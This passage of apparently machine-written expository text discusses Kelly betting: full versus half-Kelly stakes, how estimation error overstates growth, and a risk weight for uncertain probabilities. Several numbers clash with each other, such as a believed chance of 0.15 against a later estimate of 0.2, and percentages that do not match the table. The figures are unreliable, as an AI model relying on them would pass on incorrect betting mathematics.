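| 0.25 | Kelly | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.085 | 0.300 | 0.277 |
| 0.25 | Half Kelly | 0.325 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.141 | 0.130 |

The gambler who believes the chance is 0.15 overrates their edge and expects almost twice the growth they get. Their full Kelly stake isn't on the true front. Halving it lowers their actual growth by only 7% and their fluctuation by 58%, whereas a gambler who knew the true chance would lose 28% of their growth for a similar reduction in fluctuation.

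The average of the two calculated Kelly growth rates is 0.099, and the average of the actual ones is 0.083. The true maximum, 0.0915, lies between them. The estimated front overstates growth because the gambler fits the stakes to random variation in past results as well as to the true probabilities. With M horses and N past races, the average gap between calculated and actual growth is about (M − 1)/N.

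Small differences between stakes on the front matter little when the gambler has few past races to learn from. Moving the stake from 0.20 to 0.22 lowers growth by 1.3% and fluctuation by 12%, but a gambler needs 400 past races to estimate the outsider's chance with a standard error of 0.02. It is still right to stake slightly more than the believed chance, and estimation error reduces the growth lost by doing so. If the belief is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.25, staking 0.02 more than the believed chance lowers average growth by only about 0.1% and still lowers average fluctuation by 12%.

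The standard deviation s also measures how far the gambler can trust a calculated growth rate. For any fixed stakes, the estimate of g is the average log factor that those stakes would have earned in the N past races, so its standard error is s/√N. Over the next n races, the growth rate then has a total variance of v(1/n + 1/N) around the estimate. A gambler who wants to maximise growth at one standard deviation below the estimate should therefore use the risk weight

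a = √(1/n + 1/N)

A gambler who trusts their prior and cares only about expected log capital doesn't need this margin. For anyone else, *a* no longer goes to zero as *n* grows. With 64 past races and an estimated chance of 0.2, the stake on the outsider settles at 0.25 rather than Kelly's 0.20, and only more data can bring it closer to Kelly's.
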